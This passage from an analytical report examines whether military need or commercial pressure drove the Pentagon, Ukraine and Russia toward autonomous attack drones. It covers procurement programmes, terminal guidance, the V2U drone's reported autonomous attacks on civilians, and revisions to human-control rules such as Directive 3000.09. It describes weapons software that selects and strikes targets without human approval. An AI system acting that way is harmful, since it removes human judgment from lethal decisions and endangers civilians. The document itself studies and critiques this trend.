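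Metz also said the Pentagon was "no longer buying based on paper requirements". For drones like these, the test largely replaces the written requirement. Companies have to show working machines, which makes exaggerated claims easier to expose, but any loss of human control becomes harder to trace. Removing operator approval from a written requirement leaves a record, whereas pilots can give higher scores to drones that do more by themselves without anyone writing down that the Pentagon wants more autonomy.

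### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In 2025 the Pentagon moved the rest of Replicator's first phase to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new office under Special Operations Command. The group handles larger attack drones and small unmanned boats, while Drone Dominance buys the smallest aircraft. The new office's name gradually replaced Replicator's, but officials described the change as a continuation, and the commander in the Pacific said that December that Replicator was "alive".

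The group's director explained its purpose to the Senate in March 2026. His *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026) cites Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own drones, trains their operators and develops new tactics. He said Rubicon had used drones to hunt artillery and supplies behind Ukrainian lines and had shortened the time between finding a target and attacking it. Rubicon belongs to the Russian military, so the example supports the state-driven account.

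Marks also wanted industry to receive a "unified and unambiguous demand signal" and described engineers working beside troops to solve problems as they arise. This arrangement can help a company learn what soldiers need, and it lets its engineers suggest what is possible before anyone has written a requirement. Marks didn't say in his statement who would approve an attack.

LUCAS shows how an enemy and a seller can both influence a weapon. Wicker described the long-range attack drone as a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed-136, and American forces first used it in combat against Iran shortly before the March hearing. Defense One reports that the Pentagon has since chosen Shield AI to add its Hivemind software, which can pilot aircraft. If LUCAS later begins to choose targets, that ability may come from Shield AI's software, although the cheap drone itself came from an Iranian design.

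The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the White House requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much. The request was larger than all venture capital investment in defence technology in 2025, even on the broad count. But only about $1 billion of it was in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which Defense One said faced an uncertain path through Congress. If it passed, the group would have up to five years to commit that money.

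Defense One reports that members of Congress worry that Directive 3000.09 isn't suited to thousands of drones operating together. It also calls human approval of each action at that scale a "mathematical impossibility", which is too strong, because an army with enough operators could still approve each attack. But funding drones without funding operators would push the Pentagon towards less human control.

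### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth first planned a smaller command for autonomous warfare under an existing one, but on September 30, 2026, he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command instead. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". He promised to combine buying with military operations and to let "warfighters and engineers and entrepreneurs" learn together. Palmer Luckey of Anduril was a guest at the speech, where Hegseth also made him a co-director of Project Meridian.

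Hegseth set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit. His deputy, Max Strasiser, is a senior Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems. Each armed service will also create its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

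In a memo dated November 30, West and Strasiser set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to begin operating. Vincent reported that the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Creating a command of this kind requires a law, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass one in time.

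The memo also gives the command's approved mission, which is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers "while winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States. In an open letter in October, the two men had promised to measure success by how quickly troops with a problem receive a working solution, adding that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

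| Programme | Main reason officials gave | How they described success |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2023 | China's military advance | Multiple thousands of systems within two years |
| Drone Dominance, 2025 | Ukraine, and China's hold on the drone market | Lethal drones that troops find easy to use, at falling prices |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2025 | Russia's Rubicon unit | Faster development, guided by the troops who will use the weapons |
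| Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for October 2027 | Ukraine's ability to adapt | Quick solutions to problems in the field |

The Pentagon could meet all these goals and still have a person approve each strike, but companies and programme managers earn no credit under them for keeping that approval. If the command judges its staff by speed and cost, it will have to protect human control separately, through rules, testing and training.

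### Who moved first

The origins of Replicator and its successors fit the state-driven account better. Hicks chose drones that a military command had asked for, and the announcement surprised investors. The later programmes also began with government orders, from Trump and Hegseth, who could point to wars in which drones were killing many people. No company in this record proposed a programme that the government then adopted.

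Sellers did influence what officials thought was wrong with the Pentagon. Hicks began with problems that companies had been complaining about, and her charter favoured problems that commercial products might solve. Since then, officials have given people from business and finance a larger role. Metz brought his experience as an investor to Drone Dominance, West moved from finance to military buying, and Hegseth wants entrepreneurs to work directly with the troops of the new command. Government officials made these choices, but the choices have left companies better placed to influence future decisions.

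It is much less clear that either side used these programmes to reduce human control. Replicator's leaders wanted large numbers of drones quickly. They may have assumed that a person would approve each attack, or expected to relax that requirement later. Neither their history nor their stated goals shows which.

The Pentagon probably has documents that would show who started these programmes. For Replicator, the most useful is the list that Indo-Pacific Command gave the Defense Innovation Unit. Its date would show whether the command wanted the drones before Hicks's office had its plan, and its wording would show whether the command asked for weapons that choose targets or only for large numbers of weapons. Records of company briefings to the command in the preceding months would help show where the idea came from. For the later programmes, the Fort Benning score sheets could show whether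 operators preferred drones that did more on their own, and the files on Directive 3000.09 would show which weapons officials reviewed, which they exempted and whether anyone signed a waiver.

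## Why Ukraine and Russia put more autonomy into drones

American officials often cite the war in Ukraine as a reason to buy autonomous drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones now carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). If battlefield need explains the move towards autonomy, both armies should have adopted it regardless of what their companies were selling, and software should have taken over mainly the tasks that pilots can't do.

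### How pilots lose their drones

A first-person-view (FPV) drone depends on a radio link to its pilot. That link often fails close to the target, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Portable Russian jammers drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds, during which a van moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

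Terminal guidance lets the drone finish its attack without the link. Drone makers told CSIS that one of the most widely used systems is the VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while watching a reading of signal quality. If the drone meets jamming on the way, a cruise-control mode holds its height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. The pilot then finds a target and switches on the lock, and the software steers the drone to the target. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections.

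Instead of relying on software to counter jamming, a drone can trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands. This leaves no radio signal to jam, and the pilot keeps control until impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Strategist reports that Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale and has also turned to networks in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another.

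Jamming therefore explains why both armies needed something new, but it doesn't fully explain why they would accept less human control. But the cable's weight reduces a drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry, and a cable is impractical on a 200-kilometre flight. The military case for software is strongest on long flights and against moving targets.

### Hit rates, prices and numbers

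The published hit rates come from people who use, buy or sell the drones. CSIS reports that terminal guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that several interviewees in the armed forces and in companies agreed on these figures. Its interviewees also said that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without terminal guidance, so those pilots would gain much less from it.

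In 2024 a Ukrainian official gave Reuters similar hit rates of 30–50% for most FPV units and as low as 10% for new pilots, and predicted about 80% with AI, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reuters: Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones hit targets*. By the following year developers claimed to have reached 80%, but the commander of a National Guard drone unit, who had tested the technology, reported mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025).

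The software is so cheap that an army has reason to want it even if it doubts the makers' figures. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, so that each hit costs about $3,300. With a $100 module and a 75% hit rate, each hit would cost $800. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15% to 18%. Steckler puts the price of another Ukrainian module at $300, and that module would have to raise the hit rate to 24% to pay for itself.

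Estimates of how many drones have such software are rough. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it made that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) reported that Ukraine's forces expected to receive three million FPV drones that year.

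Ukraine's military probably fell well short of half. In November 2025 it was using dozens of guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025). That suggests tens of thousands of drones had these systems, or perhaps a few hundred thousand.

The clearest figure for 2026 covers only the Hornet, an attack drone that can fly more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in about three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance. Drones with AI guidance may still be a minority, because Ukraine's factories can make over eight million FPV drones a year, according to *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*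 (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026).

### What people stop deciding

Software can take over several tasks, and they differ greatly in how much human control they remove.

| What the software does | What a person still decides | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a planned route without satellite signals | The target, and often the final approach | Steering along the way |
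| Follows an object the pilot has marked | Which object to attack | The chance to break off, if the link fails |
| Points out likely targets | Whether to accept a suggestion | Being the first to judge what an object is |
| Searches an area and attacks whatever matches | The area, and the kinds of target | Whether to attack this particular object |

People can decide much of a long-range strike in advance, even when the drone flies most of the way alone. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which has hit many Russian oil refineries, follows a route that may have more than 1,000 waypoints. Before a mission, its operator receives a 15- to 20-page plan that describes the target and sets out the flight minute by minute. At the time of the CSIS study, a person still flew most of the final approach by hand.

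The further away a drone locks on, the longer it flies after the pilot's decision, and the more can change before it hits. Early Ukrainian software recognised targets at about 300 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 11 seconds. CSIS puts the average lock-on distance in combat at one kilometre, which takes 36 seconds, and the best case at two kilometres, which takes 72. If jamming cut the link just after lock-on, nobody could call the drone off if a bus pulled up beside the target.

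Software that locks on to a target can also help choose it. A Ukrainian pilot known as Mex told Reuters that his drone's software has a memory of cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he sets a point two or three kilometres from a car, he said, "it will already adjust to it." If the software moves a rough aim onto the nearest vehicle it recognises, it has partly chosen the target. Ukraine says a person must make any decision to strike, but a pilot could follow that rule without having seen the vehicle clearly.

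#### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones' software could correct their flight if the signal failed, identify and rank targets, and detonate the explosive on impact. If the link failed after an operator had picked a specific aircraft, the operator lost only the ability to steer the drone and call off the attack.

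But an operator who selects a group of aircraft may leave the software to choose which ones to hit. Just Security doesn't report how many drones lost contact with their operators, so it is unclear how much the software did. The targets were unusually suitable for software, because aircraft at a military airfield are large, distinctive and generally far from civilians.

#### The V2U

Russia's V2U attack drone seems to remove much more human control. Ukrainian intelligence said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets", as Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Ukrainian intelligence first saw it at a military event in Kazan in September 2024 and published details in June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Russian forces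 may have used it from February 2025. By May a Ukrainian specialist was reporting 30 to 50 flights a day, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

The best evidence comes from V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a later study by Bondar, they had a processor powerful enough to recognise objects but no modem or other link to an operator. Nobody could therefore have chosen a target for one of these drones in flight or stopped its attack.

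CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. The OECD incident record *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes attacks on crowds at a market.

A person could have been directing the V2Us in the reported May attack. Those recovered afterward, in June and July 2025, still had modems, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* says the modem worked with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Even a drone without a modem may not choose its own target, since its crew could have set a location or a particular object before launch. Most of the technical evidence also comes from Ukraine, which has reason to stress the danger. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, which seems fair for the later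 version.

A more recent case is harder to assess. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the debris showed that the drone had chosen its own target, according to the LB.ua interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026). But in April CSIS had described the Molniya's guidance as much simpler software that follows a moving, high-contrast object after an operator has locked on to it. Either Russia had upgraded the drone by July or the analysis overstated what it could do.

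### Who asked for it

Front-line soldiers were the first to face targets they could not hit without better guidance. One of them, Mex, said of a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it." Ukrainian developers began using AI in 2023, according to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026), and the military began its first sizeable purchase in 2024. Nataliia Kushnerska, then head of Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, told Janes and other media that Ukraine had made AI-enabled systems a pressing priority.

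The order of events suggests that jamming created the demand, companies developed a solution, and the government paid to spread it. CSIS found no written strategy behind this. Commanders broadly agreed that they wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more people to lose. The study lists market dynamics as one influence, along with pressure from the enemy and China's limits on parts exports. Nothing in this record shows that a company persuaded a reluctant army to adopt terminal guidance.

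Companies may have had more influence over what comes next. Officials told CSIS that the military's long-term aim is to automate as much as is useful but leave the decision to attack to a person. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan that goes further. Its pilots would only launch a drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone would then fly there, drop its bomb and return on its own, in radio silence. A person would still have chosen the target if it were a building at that point, but if the drone had to look for a vehicle, nobody would approve the attack. The company is fairly clearly aiming for less human control than its customer says it wants.

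Ukraine's use of the Hornet drone may already break its military's rule that a person decides whether to strike. The Hornet's maker, Eric Schmidt's American company Perennial Autonomy, developed the guidance itself. A Janes reference work describes the system as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement" of targets, and Trench Art describes Hornets autonomously hunting for supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. Neither description says whether an operator approves each strike, which the rule would require.

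### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's government sets much of what drone makers compete on. Brave1 devised a scheme in which units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or disable and each piece of equipment they destroy, then spend the points on more drones. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, who now runs Brave1, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Units must support their claims with video. In August 2025, a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

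Since that month, units have been able to spend their points in an online shop, Brave1 Market, which initially offered more than 150 models. The first brigade to use it received its drones six days after ordering, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. In less than a year, more than 400 units ordered over 500,000 drones there, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market using combat points*. These orders are in addition to the government's central purchases.

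The scheme rewards terminal guidance even if the points table doesn't list it, because units have good reason to buy the drones that will earn them the most new points. If a cheap module doubles the hit rate, drones with that module will sell. The government has also encouraged AI more directly. Fedorov said it was giving incentives for drones whose software recommends targets and controls the last moments of flight, according to *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*. In *Updated e-Points system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced a later update that gives units more points for "innovative use of technology".

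The need for video discourages units from using the most autonomous drones. A drone without a radio link can't send back pictures of its strike, so a unit would need a second drone to film it and earn the points. But the scheme awards points for results, not for approving targets carefully. If hitting a civilian van simply earns a unit nothing, the scheme discourages that strike no more than any other that earns nothing. That restraint has to come from the law, commanders and pilots.

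Ukraine's government also makes autonomy cheaper to develop. Defence ministry staff have built a large, labelled collection of war footage, and they let approved companies train recognition software on parts of it. They test the software on separate images, including some of camouflaged tanks, to measure how often it is wrong. In May 2026, after meeting the head of Palantir, Fedorov said that partners could train their models on "real data from a modern war" and Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

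All this strongly supports the view that the buyer's rules decide what competition rewards. Ukrainian companies compete hard, but the government decides what counts as a hit, what each hit is worth and which data companies can use.

### The comparison with Russia

Russia's arms industry is largely state-directed and has little venture capital. If competition among venture-backed start-ups were necessary for drones to become more autonomous, Russia should have lagged well behind.

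Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya attack drone comes with basic terminal guidance. Volunteers first built the drone from foam and plywood in garage workshops, and it reached the front by May 2024. The government then paid to expand production. CSIS puts the Molniya's original price at about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone with similar capabilities. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya's second version and 400 Lancets.

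The Russian company Kronshtadt, a private firm that depends on government contracts, also promised autonomy and failed to deliver it. It has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that Russian forces have ever used them. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Its marketing did not get swarms to the front, whereas a cheap drone that could get through jamming spread quickly.

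If the reports about the V2U are right, Russia moved at least as far as Ukraine, and perhaps earlier, in letting a weapon choose its targets. That would be good evidence that militaries can make this change without American-style start-up competition. Such competition could still have an effect elsewhere, and Russia is an imperfect test of what happens without commercial pressure.

Each army reacts to the other. Russian engineers can study captured Ukrainian drones, and CSIS says either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encrypted software takes much longer. Some of Russia's progress may therefore depend on work by Ukrainian companies. Russia's V2U drone is a partial exception, because Russia showed it in 2024, before AI guidance became common on Ukrainian FPV drones in 2025.

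The two armies also rely on the same civilian technology. CSIS identified 705 AI-related parts in Russian unmanned systems and found that American companies had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. The V2U has an Nvidia processor and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising objects in images. Companies competing for civilian customers made this equipment small, cheap and easy to buy, so Russia has relied on commercial competition even without a venture-backed weapons industry.

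Russian developers also compete, but for different rewards. Volunteer groups try to produce something that soldiers will use and the government will pay to manufacture. The AI Alliance, an association of Russian technology businesses, co-authored a 2025 draft plan for regulating AI, and CSIS says its influence moved the draft towards corporate interests such as access to data and reduced liability. But the plan covered AI in general, and the draft law that followed in March 2026 exempts defence altogether.

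### What armies at peace learn, and from whom

An army that expects to fight Russia or China has good reason to want drones that keep working when jamming cuts their link to the operator. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of the problem.

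Ukraine's other reasons apply less well to an army at peace. Ukraine has too few soldiers, and it values autonomous functions partly because people can learn to use them in less than a day. An army at peace can spend months training pilots, and it has time to test how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. It can also buy cable-guided drones for short distances. Steckler adds that even improved drone autonomy needs a lot of pilot involvement.

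Analysts and military institutions carry many of the lessons abroad. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by a NATO command, draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and companies. It found that AI in Ukraine works best when it speeds up analysis and coordination, and that people have kept control of lethal decisions. The Australian Army Research Centre sees direct implications for every country planning for war. Readers of such work could reasonably decide to buy more drones without giving up human approval.

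Sellers' claims can reach officials through the same research. The hit rates in the CSIS study come partly from manufacturers. Breaking Defense then told its American readers that a million AI-assisted drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power." The arithmetic doesn't support that, because if half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet scores two and a half times as many hits.

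Companies and governments also carry the war's lessons to other countries. In *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research body, urged the United States to help manufacture Ukraine's "combat-validated designs." Ukraine has offered its targeting technology to Britain, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026). Other European governments have bought drones because of their record in Ukraine. On July 28, 2026, troops at a US Marine exercise in California watched a Hornet launch. Five weeks later, Rozouvan reported the 10,000 Hornets and their AI-guided strikes. That is an impressive record to show buyers, but Rozouvan didn't report how often a person had chosen the target or how often the software picked the wrong one.

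## Whether American rules on human control have loosened, and for what reasons

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. Officials revised it in 2023, the Pentagon then approved a new doctrine for choosing targets, and President Trump ordered another revision of the policy in June 2026. Officials explained each step, so we can check both what changed and whether they cited enemies, speed, the lessons of war or new products as the reason.

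### The 2012 and 2023 texts of Directive 3000.09

Both versions of the directive require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and neither bans autonomous weapons. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official Pentagon news story, described the core of the policy as unchanged.

Under the 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time, an autonomous weapon attacks without further intervention by "a human operator." The 2023 definition has only "an operator," but this change doesn't let software count as the operator, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

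The 2023 revision added several checks. The Department of Defense created a working group to help the senior officials who review autonomous weapons, with members from the Joint Staff and the policy, legal, engineering, testing and AI offices. Every member must be a federal employee or on active military duty, so companies are not represented. The revision also added a set of AI principles from 2020, including one that requires people to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Officials who decide that a weapon is exempt from senior review are supposed to record that decision before formal development and again before fielding.

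Other changes gave the armed services more freedom. In 2012 the exemption for operator-supervised defensive weapons covered those protecting bases, vehicles and ships with people on them. The 2023 text extends it to weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. For crewed ships and bases, the exemption applies only to defence against attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers. The exemption for uncrewed craft has no such limit. It applies only when the weapon targets equipment, but equipment can have people inside it, so a robot boat that fired on an approaching crewed boat might arguably qualify.

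The 2012 text also covered lost communications, the problem that jamming causes in Ukraine. Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft had to be designed so that, if the link was lost, they would not attack any target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 text omits this requirement. The omission probably has little legal effect, because a weapon that found new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and need senior review. But the old requirement set a clear limit on what a jammed drone could be designed to do, whereas senior officials can approve an autonomous weapon or ask for a waiver.

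Congress has since required the defense secretary to give notice of waivers that let urgently needed weapons skip senior review. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces the provision.

Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the 2023 revision and was then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, attributed its timing to a requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He said the release was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" and described the changes as minor. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), he also said that officials wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive in the same way. The official reasons Garamone listed were advances in technology and changes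 in the department's structure and the security environment.

The 2023 revision therefore offers little support for the idea that sellers were loosening the rules. Its wider exemption helps companies that make uncrewed craft, but the revision also added paperwork and reviewers. Kathleen Hicks, the official who pushed hardest for cheap drones, kept the old standard when she approved the revision, seven months before she announced Replicator.

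Officials soon began to describe that standard more loosely. The Washington Times (2024) reported in February that the Pentagon interpreted the 2023 policy as allowing it to replace human beings with human judgment. Someone could exercise that judgment beforehand, for example by deciding where and when a weapon may operate. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a government symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a person in the loop for every autonomous decision. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a shift from people driving decisions to people supervising actions. Both men spoke under President Biden, almost a year before Hegseth took over the Pentagon.

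### Trump's order for a new directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

The deadline was September 3. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the only one outsiders can check. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new policy may stay secret. The Pentagon is also building the Autonomous Warfare Command, whose planners were due to send instructions to the armed forces by December 4, as Vincent reported.

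The memorandum contains some clues about the update. The new directive must fit a general policy that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A weapon that chooses its own targets while an operator watches could meet that definition. The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum.

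Other parts of it encourage caution. Trump called for rigorous testing and for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. Commanders remain accountable for meeting their legal obligations. But accountability is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to approve each strike, since a commander can be held accountable for a strike that nobody individually approved.

Outside readers mostly noticed the emphasis on speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from caution to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, was harsher and accused the administration of "lip service" to constitutional rights. Horowitz is less worried about the directive. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusts the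 military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields. Commanders do have good reason to avoid weapons that hit the wrong things. But a very reliable weapon could still attack without human approval, so his argument is more reassuring about accidents than about human control.

In explaining the order, Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and for dependence on single suppliers. He also said that America's competitors were deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," but he named no country or weapon. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) added that the government needed to meet "surging demand" for AI.

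The memorandum presents companies mainly as partners. It calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and the adoption of the most advanced models "without delay". But it also limits suppliers' power to block military use of their AI, a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the company Anthropic. A separate passage orders faster buying to close the gap between the AI available to the public and that available to national security staff. Commercial competition thus played a role apart from lobbying. Companies competing for civilian customers produced better AI, and officials came to see the military's older tools as a problem.

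The yearly review may eventually matter more than this particular update. Under the ten-year cycle, a company or general who wanted a looser rule might have had to wait a long time for a chance to get one. Now they will have a chance every year. The reviews will also be a chance to tighten the rules after an accident. There is a good practical case for holding them often, too. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new inventions can make an AI policy obsolete within six months.

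### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Directive 3000.09 deals with weapons, while the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine covers matters such as how military staff find possible targets, decide which to attack and choose what to attack them with. The Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it, and the 2018 edition remains the only public one.

Bloomberg revealed the new doctrine on June 25 after seeing internal documents, and everything outsiders know about its wording comes from that report. The doctrine describes a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026). Under the current approach, a person starts each action (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

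The Russian state outlet Sputnik, a less dependable source, reports a stronger passage. Its *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Bloomberg report, says the doctrine warns that the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an interest in making American policy sound alarming, and the passage's exact wording is uncertain because it has been translated.

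How much control a person keeps depends largely on what counts as an "action." Suppose software detects a missile launcher in a satellite picture. It might send a drone for a closer look, compare the launcher with a list of approved targets, pick a weapon, draft an order and then fire. If the software is allowed to start every step except firing, a person still approves the attack, but the software has already done much of the work of choosing the target.

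An attack that needs an officer's approval doesn't go ahead if the officer is busy, unsure or out of contact. If the software may also fire while an officer only monitors it, the attack goes ahead unless the officer notices the problem and acts in time. The published fragments of the doctrine don't show which of these arrangements the Pentagon intends.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools don't select and strike targets on their own, and that military leaders still decide when to use force. The official was describing current tools, so the statement doesn't contradict the quoted passage of the doctrine, which is about future ones.

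The Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the revision resulted from several years of study. Its spokesperson said the revision drew on lessons from a range of operations, and Amoussou adds that it took account of progress in AI. Wondrasek reports that it also aimed to "increase the tempo of operations." He says the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them. Wondrasek writes for a software company's blog and relies on others' reporting, so these details deserve some caution too.

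*Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, makes a serious case for monitoring. It argues that operators are poorly placed to second-guess individual targeting decisions under fire and should instead watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as attacks drifting away from the expected pattern. For example, a monitor who sees a system attack 40 vehicles in an hour when it normally attacks ten can stop it without having judged any single vehicle.

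This approach is weak because a monitor may need to see many mistakes before a pattern appears. Suppose that 2% of a system's attacks normally hit the wrong target and a fault doubles the rate to 4%. After 100 attacks, the monitor would expect about four mistakes instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A person who examines each target might prevent some of those mistakes if there is enough time. ARI argues that there won't be. It expects supervision to become rubber-stamping because people will be short of time and tend to trust machines. That danger applies to approving attacks as well as to monitoring them.

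### The Senate committee's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that urges wider use of autonomy. According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

The bill would reach further than Directive 3000.09 because it covers planning as well as weapons. It would also be harder to undo, since a defense secretary can reissue a directive but only Congress can repeal a law. The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and it would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Under the committee's draft, as Liang described it, operators would also need to be able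 to intervene or stop a weapon.

The bill would leave the central phrase as vague as before, because it doesn't say what level of human judgment is appropriate. A court or a congressional committee would have trouble showing that an officer who glanced at a target for ten seconds had broken the law. The requirement that operators be able to stop a weapon is easier to test.

Senators gave different reasons for acting. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, said current law wasn't keeping up with AI and that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Rounds, a Republican, said any policy has to take account of what adversaries introduce. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what officials were considering for the new directive. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to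 go to war.

The bill hadn't reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer, and the House would have to agree to its wording before it could become law. Horowitz supports a law making people central to decisions about force, and said this was an area where "Congress could make a difference."

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

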